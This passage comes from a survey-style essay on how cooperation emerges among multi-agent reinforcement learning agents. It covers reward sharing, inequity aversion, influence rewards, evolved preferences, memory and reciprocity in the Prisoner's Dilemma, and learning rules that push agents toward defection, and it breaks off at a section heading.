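Here $\rho_i$ is the hero's own reward and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average over its team. At $\tau = 0$ each hero receives only its own reward, and at $\tau = 1$ all five receive the same reward. Suppose a hero loses 1 point by dying and its teammates gain 4 points in total. The hero's blended reward then changes by $-(1-\tau) + \tau(4-1)/5$, or $1.6\tau - 1$, so the sacrifice increases it only if $\tau$ is above 0.625.

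Berner and colleagues ultimately aimed for $\tau = 1$ because they wanted the heroes to play for the team, but they kept $\tau$ lower early in training. A hero rewarded for a teammate's good move learns little about its own moves, so sharing less of the reward gave each hero clearer feedback while it was learning to fight.

OpenAI Five supports the view, although its designers removed a conflict of interest that they had introduced themselves. Only a team can win Dota 2, so teammates have no real conflict in the game itself. Individual rewards for gold and survival created one, and the "team spirit" setting removed it by sharing rewards among teammates. The designers also settled part of the division of labour by deducting 0.15 points for every second a hero spent in the wrong lane and by using scripts to choose which items to buy.

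In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues removed all the rewards except those for winning and losing. The agents learned much more slowly but eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. They played the opening worse than agents trained on the full rewards, but they had learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game. The detailed rewards were evidently not necessary for teamwork, although the whole team still shared the reward that remained.

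### Letting match results set the rewards

Designers can use an automatic search to set the weights on different rewards. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) did this in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* for simulated two-on-two soccer, where each match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

They trained 32 agents by *population-based training*, which combines ordinary learning with selection. For each match, the system drew four agents at random and split them into two teams. An agent whose expected win rate against another fell below 47% could be overwritten with a copy of a stronger agent's network and settings, with small random changes. These settings included a weight and a separate discount factor for each of several simple rewards, such as ones that help a beginner explore. An agent could therefore pursue the simple rewards over a short horizon while valuing a goal far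 in the future.

Over training, selection moved the agents away from immediate individual rewards and towards the result of the match. The agents first moved at random, then chased the ball, and then took account of the other agents as they played. Liu and colleagues stress that none of the simple rewards itself encouraged cooperation.

They took the idea from earlier work by Max Jaderberg and colleagues on capture the flag, a first-person video game in which teams of two agents reached human level. That system also evolved its agents' internal rewards for events in the game.

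These experiments weaken the claim that designers have to write cooperation into the reward by hand. They are much weaker evidence against the broader claim that cooperation comes from shared incentives, because selection favoured agents whose teams won. Teammates won or lost together, and because partners were drawn at random, an agent did well only if it could play with many different teammates.

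Rewarding teamwork directly may not help. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, a 2021 study of players with humanlike bodies, the researchers added rewards meant to encourage coordinated play. The players moved and controlled the ball about as well as before, but they sent it towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly and did worse overall. The researchers concluded that such rewards are hard to design and can conflict with one another. They also thought their population of 16 agents may have been too small to tune so many reward weights.

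### Two games without a team

In these team games, agents win or lose only as a team. A better test of cooperation is a game in which each agent does best by leaving the sacrifices to others. Much of the work has used two such games, Cleanup and Harvest, on which Guo and colleagues based the Clean Up and Commons Harvest games in their 2025 suite. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules of Cleanup and Harvest in detail.

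In both games, five agents act on a grid for 1,000 steps, and each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself. An apple gives a reward of 1. An agent can also fine another, which subtracts 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's.

In Cleanup, apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and above a certain level of waste they stop growing. Each episode begins just above that level, so no agent can eat until at least one of them cleans the river, and cleaning gives no direct reward.

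In Harvest, the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many other apples are within two squares. With three or more nearby, the chance is 5% per step, so an apple returns after 20 steps on average. With two it is 2%, and with one it is 0.5%, so regrowth takes 200 steps on average. With none it is zero, and that patch stays bare until the episode ends.

Selfish learners do badly at both Cleanup and Harvest. When Wang and colleagues used population-based training with no social term in the reward, the group's total reward settled at about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what the group gets if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Hughes and colleagues needed a group reward even to check that Cleanup was a social dilemma. To obtain policies that cooperated reliably, they disabled cleaning for some agents and gave the others a small reward for the group's success.

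### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues did not want to train agents on the group's total reward, because this "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism". They used a model from behavioural economics instead, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. For $N$ players with payoffs $r_1, \dots, r_N$, player $i$ receives

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

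The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for having less than others, a crude model of envy. The $\beta$ term penalises it for having more, a crude model of guilt.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a lone defector is 6 points ahead, so guilt reduces its 4 points to $4 - 6\beta$. If $\beta$ is above one third, this is less than the 2 points from mutual cooperation, and greed no longer gives a reason to defect. But a lone cooperator is 6 points behind and gets $-2 - 6\alpha$, which is still $-2$ without envy and lower with it. Fear therefore remains, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is best only if the other agent cooperates too. The designer does less for the agents here than by mixing their rewards, which removes both greed and fear.

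Agents in Cleanup and Harvest eat at different times, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards count for less, and let every agent see everyone's total. An apple then affects the comparison for many steps, so a small $\beta$ can have a large effect. They got their best results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

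Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste while the rest harvested. Envy did not help there, because fining an idle agent does not teach it to clean. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. But a single envious agent could make the group harvest sustainably by fining agents that took too much, though the fines used up much of what the group gained.

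The guilt and envy terms also help agents learn about consequences their actions would have anyway. Overharvesting hurts the group only much later, so an agent has difficulty connecting the loss with its cause. Guilt and envy penalise the behaviour while it is happening. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared.

A simpler experiment shows how closely behaviour followed the reward. Two agents were in separate rooms. One had all the apples and could press a button to send the uneaten ones to the other. Selfish agents never pressed the button, but guilty agents did, even though pressing it could only reduce their own supply of apples. It is hard to call this generosity emergent, because the reward function rewards it almost directly.

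Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are easy to exploit. Guilt produced cooperation only when most of the group had it.

### A reward for influencing others

A designer can also pay for something that is not obviously cooperative. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what others did. In addition to its ordinary reward, agent $k$ received a weighted amount of

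$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\big\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big]$$

The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent $j$'s actions given what agent $k$ actually did. The second averages over the other actions $k$ might have taken. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are, and it is zero if $k$'s choice makes no difference. Suppose $j$ has two possible actions and would choose the first with probability 0.5 on average, but $k$'s action raises this to 0.9. Agent $k$ then receives a reward of about 0.37 before weighting. The formula doesn't include any agent's payoff, so it rewards $k$ as much for misleading $j$ as for helping it.

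In practice, the influence was often helpful. In one run of Cleanup, the agent trained to influence others moved only when it was going to an apple, so the others could tell from its movements when there were apples they could not see. In another test, one agent was trapped in a box, and the other could open the box or eat apples, which never ran out. Selfish agents opened the box in 0% of trials. Agents rewarded for influence opened it in 88%, because a freed agent can respond in many more ways than a trapped one.

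Jaques and colleagues compared the group's total reward under three versions of the method with the results for inequity aversion:

| Training reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by predicting others' actions | 392 | 588 |

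All three versions did better than selfish learning in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. In the third version, agents could train independently. Each learned to predict the others' actions and used its predictions to calculate its influence on them, without seeing anyone else's reward or policy.

This is some evidence against the view that designers must reward cooperation itself. However, the scores come from the settings, including the weight on influence, that earned the group the most reward in a search. In choosing that weight, the designers were in effect selecting for cooperation. The advantage held across the five best settings of each method, so it did not depend on one lucky choice. Jaques and colleagues caution that whether influence leads to cooperation may depend on the game.

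### Altruism and fairness together

Jaques and colleagues also rewarded agents directly for the other agents' total reward. Groups earned more this way, but very unequally. In Cleanup, whenever a group's total reward exceeded 20, at least one of its agents ended with zero or negative reward of its own. An agent trained this way can be rewarded for cleaning all day while the others eat apples, even if it eats none itself.

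Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tried to correct this by combining altruism with a preference for equality. For two agents with positive returns, their formula is

$$U = \big(\alpha\, R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the agent's own return. If $\rho = 1$, this is the simple mixture from the start of this section, with $w = 1-\alpha$. Lower values of $\rho$ reduce the benefit of an unequal result. In Cleanup, $\alpha$ was 0.3 and $\rho$ was 0.2. With these values, an agent scores 10 if it and its partner have 10 apples each, but only 4.3 if it has 18 and its partner has 2. The preference is still more altruistic than fair, since the agent scores 10.2 if it has 2 apples and its partner has 18.

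They tested pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where attempts to clean failed half the time. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it tried to clean at least 50 times per episode on average, and ran each method ten times:

| Training reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Group reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
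| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |

With the selfish reward, one agent cleaned and the other ate in every run, so the incentive to defect did not make both idle. Sharing rewards equally had the same result. Those pairs cleaned almost as often as the altruistic and fair ones, but one agent did all the cleaning and the group earned much less. The combined preference also gave the highest group reward in Harvest, 0.72 per step against 0.49 for selfish agents, though this comparison used only one random seed.

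These results show that a shared incentive does not determine how well agents cooperate. They also show that much depends on the designer, since Wei and colleagues searched for values of both parameters that worked and used a different $\rho$ in each game. Both values of $\alpha$ put 70% of the weight on the partner, more than twice the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. The agents rarely punished free riders, and the experiments that compared the methods had only two agents. Weights chosen this way may stop working if the payoffs change. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) addresses this problem.

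### Whether selection can replace the designer

One reply to this view is that many animals also have social preferences, such as an evolved tendency to care for others, and people don't generally call their cooperation fake because of it. If selection can produce such preferences in artificial agents, designers don't have to write them into the reward.

Wang and colleagues tested this in Cleanup and Harvest. They added to each agent's ordinary reward an internal one, calculated by a tiny neural network with two hidden units from every player's recent rewards. Selection slowly changed the network's weights, which stayed fixed while an agent learned. The population had 50 agents, five of which played in each game.

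Evolutionary theory predicts that altruism will not spread among randomly matched agents if each has its own internal reward and survives according to its own score. The researchers therefore also tried two other arrangements. In one, they ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. In the other, all five players in a game used the same internal reward, and selection favoured internal rewards that benefited the group.

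| Internal reward | Partners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| None | Of similar cooperativeness | No better |
| One per agent, selected on the agent's own score | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected on the agent's own score | Of similar cooperativeness | Very high in both games |
| One per group, selected on the group's score | Random | About as high |

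The successful groups did as well as agents with the hand-written inequity aversion. Different preferences evolved in the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the preference was more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to respond when others took too many apples.

The experiment supports half of the reply. Researchers do not have to write the preference by hand, and an evolved preference may suit a game better than one they would have guessed. But individual selection with random partners, which involved the least help from the designers, failed in Cleanup. In the arrangements that worked, the designers either measured cooperativeness and kept cooperators together, or selected for the group's total score. Selecting for the group's score is a form of shared reward, applied over generations instead of at every step.

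In nature, cooperators can meet without a designer arranging it, for example by living among relatives. Wang and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting this kind of sorting emerge within the simulation. If agents sorted themselves and social preferences then evolved, that would be much better evidence that a population can produce for itself what designers have so far put into the reward.

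## The view that agents need to remember whom they have dealt with

In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, selection on individual scores produced high cooperation only when the designers kept cooperators together. Agents could in principle do this sorting themselves, by refusing to help co-players that had cheated them, but they would have to remember which ones those were. On the view that memory is missing, this is why cooperation between self-interested agents keeps breaking down. The argument has three premises:

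1. A self-interested agent goes on cooperating only if its co-players respond later to a defection.
2. To respond, a co-player must recall who defected.
3. Agents that lose their memory after each episode, or cannot tell co-players apart, cannot do this from one encounter to the next.

If all three hold, cooperation between agents that keep meeting again needs a memory that outlasts the episode and keeps co-players apart.

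### When cooperation pays

The Prisoner's Dilemma used so far pays each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2. Suppose the co-player uses *grim trigger*, a strategy that cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects forever.

If another round follows with probability $\gamma$, the payoff formula in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* gives an agent that always cooperates an expected total of

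$$2 + 2\gamma + 2\gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}$$

An agent that defects now gets 4, and after that it can do no better than 0. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} \geq 4, \quad \text{that is, if } \gamma \geq 0.5$$

Defecting later doesn't help, because the agent faces the same comparison in every round. At the threshold, a game lasts two rounds on average. In Baker's training games, where $\gamma$ was 0.9, permanent cooperation with such a co-player would be worth 20 and defection 4. With other payoffs, the threshold is $(T-R)/(T-P)$.

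The calculation assumes that the co-player remembers the defection. If the co-player forgot each round, the agent could repeatedly defect and collect 4 points. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* points out that players without memory can use only unconditional strategies, such as cooperating with a fixed probability. Against any such strategy, defecting earns 2 points more per round than cooperating.

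### What the folk theorem guarantees

The 0.5 threshold illustrates a much more general result, called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If two sufficiently patient players repeat a game endlessly, an equilibrium can produce any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can always secure 0 by defecting, so any pattern of play that averages more than 0 for both players qualifies.

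Their proof also makes the threats credible, meaning players would want to carry out a punishment when the time came. With three or more players, this requires a further condition that lets the group reward those who punish.

The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that learning agents will find it or prefer it to the alternatives. Permanent defection is an equilibrium however patient the players are. Very patient players can also settle into a lopsided arrangement in which they cooperate for two rounds and one exploits the other in the third, for averages of about 2.7 for the exploiter and 0.7 for the other player. The theorem assumes that the same players keep meeting, observe one another's actions and can respond to anything in the history of the game. These assumptions include the memory that, on this view, artificial agents lack.

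### Tit-for-tat and its mistakes

Grim trigger is a poor strategy in practice, because a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last move, cooperates again once the co-player does. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Axelrod attributed its success to never defecting first, retaliating when provoked, forgiving afterwards and being easy to understand.

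But tit-for-tat does badly against itself when agents make mistakes. Suppose agent A defects by accident in round 3:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects (mistake) | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Agent B** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

In round 4, B retaliates while A copies B's earlier cooperation and goes back to cooperating. A then retaliates in turn. The two alternate between earning 4 and −2, each averaging 1 per round instead of 2, until another mistake breaks the pattern and may either restore cooperation or lock both into defection.

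*Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues, 2011) describes several variants that fix this. *Generous tit-for-tat* forgives a defection about one time in three, so a mistake between two such agents leads to an average of two retaliations before cooperation resumes. A permanent defector still does worse than it would by cooperating, because it gets 4 points in only a third of the rounds, or 1.3 per round instead of 2. *Contrite tit-for-tat* cooperates after its own accidental defection and does not retaliate when punished for it. *Tit-for-two-tats* retaliates only after two defections in a row.

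Another alternative is *win-stay, lose-shift*, in which an agent repeats its last move if that move brought a high reward and otherwise switches. After a mistake, two agents using it both defect once and then return to cooperation. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that this strategy is stable if mistakes are rare and the benefit of cooperation is large compared with what an agent gives up to cooperate.

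These repairs address mistaken actions, but they still require an agent to know what its co-player did. *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks* notes that most studies assume perfect memory.

### One partner or many

An obvious objection is that tit-for-tat needs to remember only one move, which an ordinary recurrent state can easily hold. More memory isn't necessary for stability either. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) identifies strategies that look back over a fixed number of the co-player's moves and sustain full cooperation, even if the co-player remembers more. People seem to need little memory too. In the laboratory games of *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, cooperation rose sharply when players could see any history, and peaked when they could see two rounds.

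The objection holds for two agents that play each other continuously. But an agent playing tit-for-tat with many partners must remember the last move each one made, and it may have to retain that memory through a long series of dealings with others.

Stevens and colleagues tested how well people remember what their partners did. They showed 216 participants the names and photographs of simulated partners, each of which cooperated or defected at random, then repeatedly asked what a given partner had done last time and paid them for correct answers. Participants were wrong 9.5% of the time with 5 partners, 22.5% with 10 and 24% with 15. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so a rate of 24% means that people were guessing about half the time. The number of earlier meetings with a partner made no difference, but even one encounter with another partner in between roughly doubled the error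 rate.

The researchers built these error rates into a simulated population of 99 agents, initially split equally among nine strategies, including tit-for-tat and its variants. Each agent played ten rounds with each of ten partners, and successful strategies spread. Permanent defection took over in 83% of the runs and grim trigger in the other 17%. Only 6.2% of the final interactions were cooperative. With the lower error rates that people had shown with five partners, the cooperative share rose to just 12.8%.

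The simulation probably makes forgetting look worse than it is. When its agents forgot what had happened, they remembered the opposite, so they punished cooperators and rewarded defectors. But forgetting can undermine cooperation even without false memories. In *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, agents that forgot a partner's last move fell back on a default behaviour. Tit-for-tat still lost its dominance as soon as recall was less than perfect, and the population ended up either cooperating half the time or defecting entirely.

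Perfect memory would not fully solve it either. Suppose an agent deals with $k$ co-players in turn, so that it meets each of them once every $k$ rounds. If it cheats one of them, the punishment starts only $k$ rounds later, and the condition for cooperation becomes

$$\gamma^k \geq 0.5$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this holds for up to six co-players and fails for seven or more, even if none of them forgets anything. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it holds for up to 68. Private memory is most useful when there are many partners and they meet rarely, but past a certain point the threat of retaliation is too far in the future to matter.

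### What episodic memory adds

The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the term *episodic memory* in 1972 for memory of particular events, each with its own time and place. He called general knowledge semantic memory. Remembering that a car dealer sold you a faulty car last June is episodic memory, while knowing that some car dealers cheat is semantic memory.

Suppose agent A cheats agent B in episode 12, and they next meet in episode 300. B's recurrent state has been reset since then. Even without resets, it would be a bad place to keep the event, because it has a fixed size and B updates it at every step. The event has also hardly changed B's weights, because it was one among thousands. An episodic store could record the event after one occurrence and retrieve it when A reappeared, provided that B could recognise A.

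The argument from reciprocity doesn't quite establish a need for episodic memory, though, because a lasting score for each co-player would satisfy all three premises. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, direct reciprocity requires identifying each partner and remembering the history of interactions. A summary of that history may be enough. Tit-for-tat needs only each co-player's last move, and a more forgiving strategy could use a running score. Stevens and colleagues suggest that people do something similar, sorting partners into types instead of tracking every choice.

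Storing events is better than storing a score when the meaning of an event becomes clear only later. In Baker's harder test of reputation, a simple score would penalise a partner for defecting in self-defence. An agent that remembered the events could work out who had started the conflict.

### Cooperation without remembering what others did

Recent work on evolution casts doubt on the second premise. In *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), the physicists Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel found that high levels of cooperation can evolve without explicit reciprocity, as long as individuals recognise their opponents consistently and are more willing to cooperate with some than with others.

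Morozov explained the idea in *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (Nautilus, 2026), using payoffs five times those above. In the standard model, each individual has a single probability of cooperating with anyone it meets, and the population collapses into defection within about 500 generations. In the new model, an individual might cooperate with its own group and a second group but cheat a third. Individuals can recognize others by appearance, so they don't have to remember what an opponent did before.

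This supports the claim that agents must be able to tell one another apart, but not the claim that they must remember past conduct. The cooperation it produces is closer to favouritism than to reciprocity. One group takes over and the population is stable until a new mutant outcompetes that group and a chaotic transition follows. These individuals also don't learn.

*The Emergence of Cooperation in the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma* (Di, Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes 10,000 agents that learned but could not recognise one another. Each agent kept a running average of what it had earned by cooperating and another of what it had earned by defecting, and usually chose the action with the higher average. As defection spread, its payoff fell, and agents began to switch between the two actions. When most of them happened to switch to cooperation at the same time, they all did well and their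 averages for cooperation rose. Defection then became tempting again, and the cycle repeated.

These averages, which Di and colleagues call memory, contain nothing about any particular co-player, so they are closer to what other agents store in their weights. The cycles appeared only if each agent played enough opponents per round for its payoff to reflect how the whole population was behaving. Agents can evidently cooperate for a time without remembering anyone. The cooperation kept collapsing, as the memory view would predict, but the experiment had no comparison group of agents that could recognise each other.

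### Choosing partners from experience

Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let learning agents use their memories to choose partners. They placed 900 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours. At every step, each agent chose which neighbours to play with, and two agents played only if both agreed. An agent then had to cooperate with all its partners or defect against all of them, so it could punish a particular defector only by refusing to play with it. Each agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for choosing whether to cooperate, and both received a record of recent rounds.

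Two agents that both cooperated each received 1, an agent that defected against a cooperator received $b$, and all others received 0. Nearly all the agents learned to cooperate when $b$ was 1.2 or less. In a comparison population that imitated successful neighbours instead of learning by trial and error, only 54% cooperated even at $b = 1.1$. Early in training, neighbouring cooperators played each other 77% of the time, compared with 45% for neighbouring defectors. Clusters of cooperators formed, and defectors at the edges of these clusters found fewer agents to exploit.

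Longer memory helped sustain cooperation. When $b$ rose from 1.2 to 1.22, agents that saw the last four rounds mostly kept cooperating, but among agents that saw only the latest round, the share of cooperators fell from 64% to 19%.

There are several reasons for caution about this apparent support for the view. The "long-term experiences" of the title covered four rounds with neighbours that never changed, and short memory is supposed to be enough in that situation. The setting that controlled how many rounds agents saw also changed how they averaged past payoffs during learning, so either change could have caused the improvement. Agents avoided defectors equally well whatever their memory length, so the benefit did not come from recognising defectors better. The dilemma was also unusually mild, because cooperating with a defector gave a payoff no lower than mutual defection.

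### Reciprocity with a delay

Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, designed a task in which agents could benefit from leaving things for one another. They took the idea from *Manitokan*, effigies at which travellers from the Plains Indigenous nations of North America left surplus food, medicine and tools for whoever came next. Their grid had four quadrants, each with its own kind of berry, and trees in the centre where agents could leave berries for others. The reward came only at the end of the episode and grew exponentially with the number of kinds an agent collected. Every step carried a small penalty, and agents could walk much less by exchanging berries at the centre.

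Four agents trained for 7,000 episodes with a standard method. Early on they sometimes dropped berries, but the drop rate then fell almost to zero. By the end they mostly stayed in their own quadrants and kept what they picked, even though they could have earned more.

Nguyen and colleagues list episodic memory among their keywords and call for algorithms that can connect actions with much later rewards. But they did not train any agents with episodic memory, so the experiment cannot show whether it would have helped. The experiment also tests a different kind of memory from the one in the argument. A berry left under a tree has nothing to identify who left it, so an agent cannot repay whoever did. It needs to remember where the exchange takes place and that leaving berries there eventually pays off, and all of this happens within one episode.

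In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, two of the same researchers, Malenfant and Richards (2025), isolated part of the difficulty in a smaller task. Two agents each had a door to open, but they had only one key to share. An agent earned a small reward for opening its own door, and both earned a larger one if both doors were opened. To make the larger reward possible, the first agent had to drop the key after using it. Agents saw only the nine squares around them, and one that found the key could not tell whether the other had left it there.

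An agent that had opened its door had no further use for the key, so this was not a social dilemma. Yet with every algorithm the researchers tried, trained agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random, even though all the trained agents had a recurrent state. Telling them whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help. Adding the agent's own last action to its observation, so that it could register having dropped the key, did help. With this change, agents trained by a plain policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they led to higher rewards, did much better than random, though their results varied widely.

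So a small piece of missing memory mattered a great deal, but it was about the agent's own behaviour, not its partner's. Malenfant and Richards suggest that a longer or retrievable memory might help further. However, agents trained with more elaborate methods, including Proximal Policy Optimization, still failed despite having the same recurrent state and the same information about their last action.

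## The view that the learning rule, and not memory, is the obstacle

In the hidden-gift task of Malenfant and Richards, agents with the same recurrent state and observations succeeded or failed depending on the algorithm that trained them. On this view, cooperation in general depends on the training algorithm in the same way. An agent that can see the whole history of a game will still learn to defect, because early in training its co-players' behaviour does not depend on that history.

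### Why untrained agents learn to defect

With the payoffs used so far, an agent that cooperates gives up 2, which it can recover only if its cooperation makes the co-player more likely to cooperate later. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which cooperating now, instead of defecting, raises the chance that the co-player cooperates in the next round, and suppose the effect ends there. The co-player's cooperation is worth 4 to the agent, so with a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating pays only if

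$$0.9 \times 4 \times \Delta > 2, \quad \text{that is, if } \Delta > 0.56$$

Against tit-for-tat, $\Delta$ is 1, so the agent gives up 2 by cooperating and gets back 3.6. Against a generous version that forgives one defection in three, $\Delta$ is two thirds and the agent gets back 2.4. If the co-player forgave half of all defections, the agent would get back only 1.8, so it would do better to defect.

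An untrained neural network usually acts much the same whatever it observes, so $\Delta$ is close to zero and cooperating loses 2. The learning algorithm therefore makes cooperation less likely in every situation. The same happens to the co-player, and soon neither agent cooperates often enough for the other to learn a response to it. Starting with more varied behaviour would help only a little. If a co-player's chances of cooperating after cooperation and after defection were two random numbers between 0 and 1, the first would exceed the second by more than 0.56 about one time in ten.

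A longer memory does not change the calculation. An agent that sees 100 past rounds has more to respond to, but before training it does not respond to any of those rounds. If a response lasted several rounds, a smaller $\Delta$ would be enough, but some response is always necessary.

### Learners with memory that still defect

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) reports the contrast that this calculation predicts. Its agents used Q-learning, estimating the return from each action in each situation (the action's *Q-value*) and usually picking the action with the highest estimate. All of them learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat strategy, but all had difficulty against another learner.

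Memory still made some difference. The agents that did best were those that saw longer histories, explored for longer, or stored their estimates in a table instead of a recurrent network. A recurrent network can in theory retain events from any point in the past, so a greater potential to remember was not enough to improve results.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, ran a similar test under favourable conditions. Their agents saw both players' last moves, which is enough to play tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift. Each game lasted 20 rounds on average, and the agents began as if both had just cooperated. Cooperation emerged reliably only when exploiting a cooperator earned a lower reward than cooperating with it, which meant the game was no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. People in laboratory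 games find cooperative strategies under conditions comparable to those in the test.

Lerer and Peysakhovich agree that some memory is necessary. But permanent defection is still an equilibrium when agents have memory, and self-play was much more likely to end there.

### Agents built to respond

If learners defect because nobody responds to them, a designer can supply an agent that responds from the start. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this for games in which cooperating takes many steps. They first trained two policies by self-play, a defecting one in which each agent learned from its own reward, and a cooperative one in which each learned from the sum of both rewards. In the game itself, the agent begins with the cooperative policy and then proceeds as follows:

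1. When the co-player departs from what the cooperative policy would have done in its place, the agent simulates how play would continue after each of the two actions. The difference in the co-player's average reward is an estimate of what it gained by departing.
2. The agent adds this gain to a running total.
3. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for long enough that the co-player loses more than it gained.
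4. The agent then resets the total and returns to cooperating.

They tested this in Coins, a game in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 5-by-5 grid. Any coin is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2. The average scores per game were:

| Agent | Score against its own copy | Score against the defecting policy | Defecting policy's score against it |
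|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the cooperative policy | 68 | −56 | 109 |
| Always uses the defecting policy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Switches between them | 63 | −14 | 32 |

A co-player that cooperated with the switching agent scored 65, about twice as much as one that defected. The simulations also mattered, because a grim-trigger agent without them treated harmless differences in play as defection and scored only 2 against its own copy.

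Lerer and Peysakhovich then fixed the switching agent's policy and trained an ordinary selfish agent against it. The selfish agent learned to cooperate, although the same kind of agent exploited a partner that always cooperated. The switching agent did not learn to reciprocate. Lerer and Peysakhovich scripted when it would punish and for how long, and they trained its cooperative policy with a shared reward. Its memory consisted of a running total and a count of the punishment steps left, and neither carried over to another game.

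A method from October 2026 removes the need for shared rewards in training. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, have an agent learn a Q-function, which estimates its return, from its own rewards alone. The agent also learns to predict how its co-player will respond to each of its actions. Its cooperative policy then maximises

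$$Q^C(a, b) = Q(a, b) + \alpha\, Q(\hat{b}, a)$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action, $b$ is the co-player's and $\hat{b}$ is the predicted response. The second term estimates what the agent would earn if the two swapped places, and $\alpha$ is its weight. A defecting policy subtracts this term instead of adding it.

The effect is close to that of sharing rewards. Suppose the agent plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and expects its co-player to cooperate. Cooperating is worth $2 + 2\alpha$ and defecting is worth $4 - 2\alpha$, so the agent cooperates if $\alpha$ is above 0.5. At that value the co-player has one third of the total weight, which is also the threshold when the two rewards are mixed directly. The agent doesn't need to see the co-player's rewards, but it assumes that they resemble its own.

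The cooperative policy was easy to exploit when used alone. In a version of the dilemma where mutual cooperation pays each player 3, the agent earned 0.7 per round against a learner trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, which earned 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore added a switching rule based on Lerer and Peysakhovich's. With this rule, the two players earned a combined 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two ordinary learners playing each other. The rule worked even when the agent was learning both of its policies during play.

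The results were less clear in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Clean Up on a small grid. The average total reward was 14 for two ordinary learners, 16 for an ordinary learner paired with the switching agent, and 18 for one paired with the agent that always cooperated, but the spread within each group was as large as most of these differences. The switching agent fired its beam about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 for cooperative agents trained together. Punishing a partner is of limited use when the main difficulty is coordinating who cleans and who picks apples.

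### Learning that anticipates the co-player's learning

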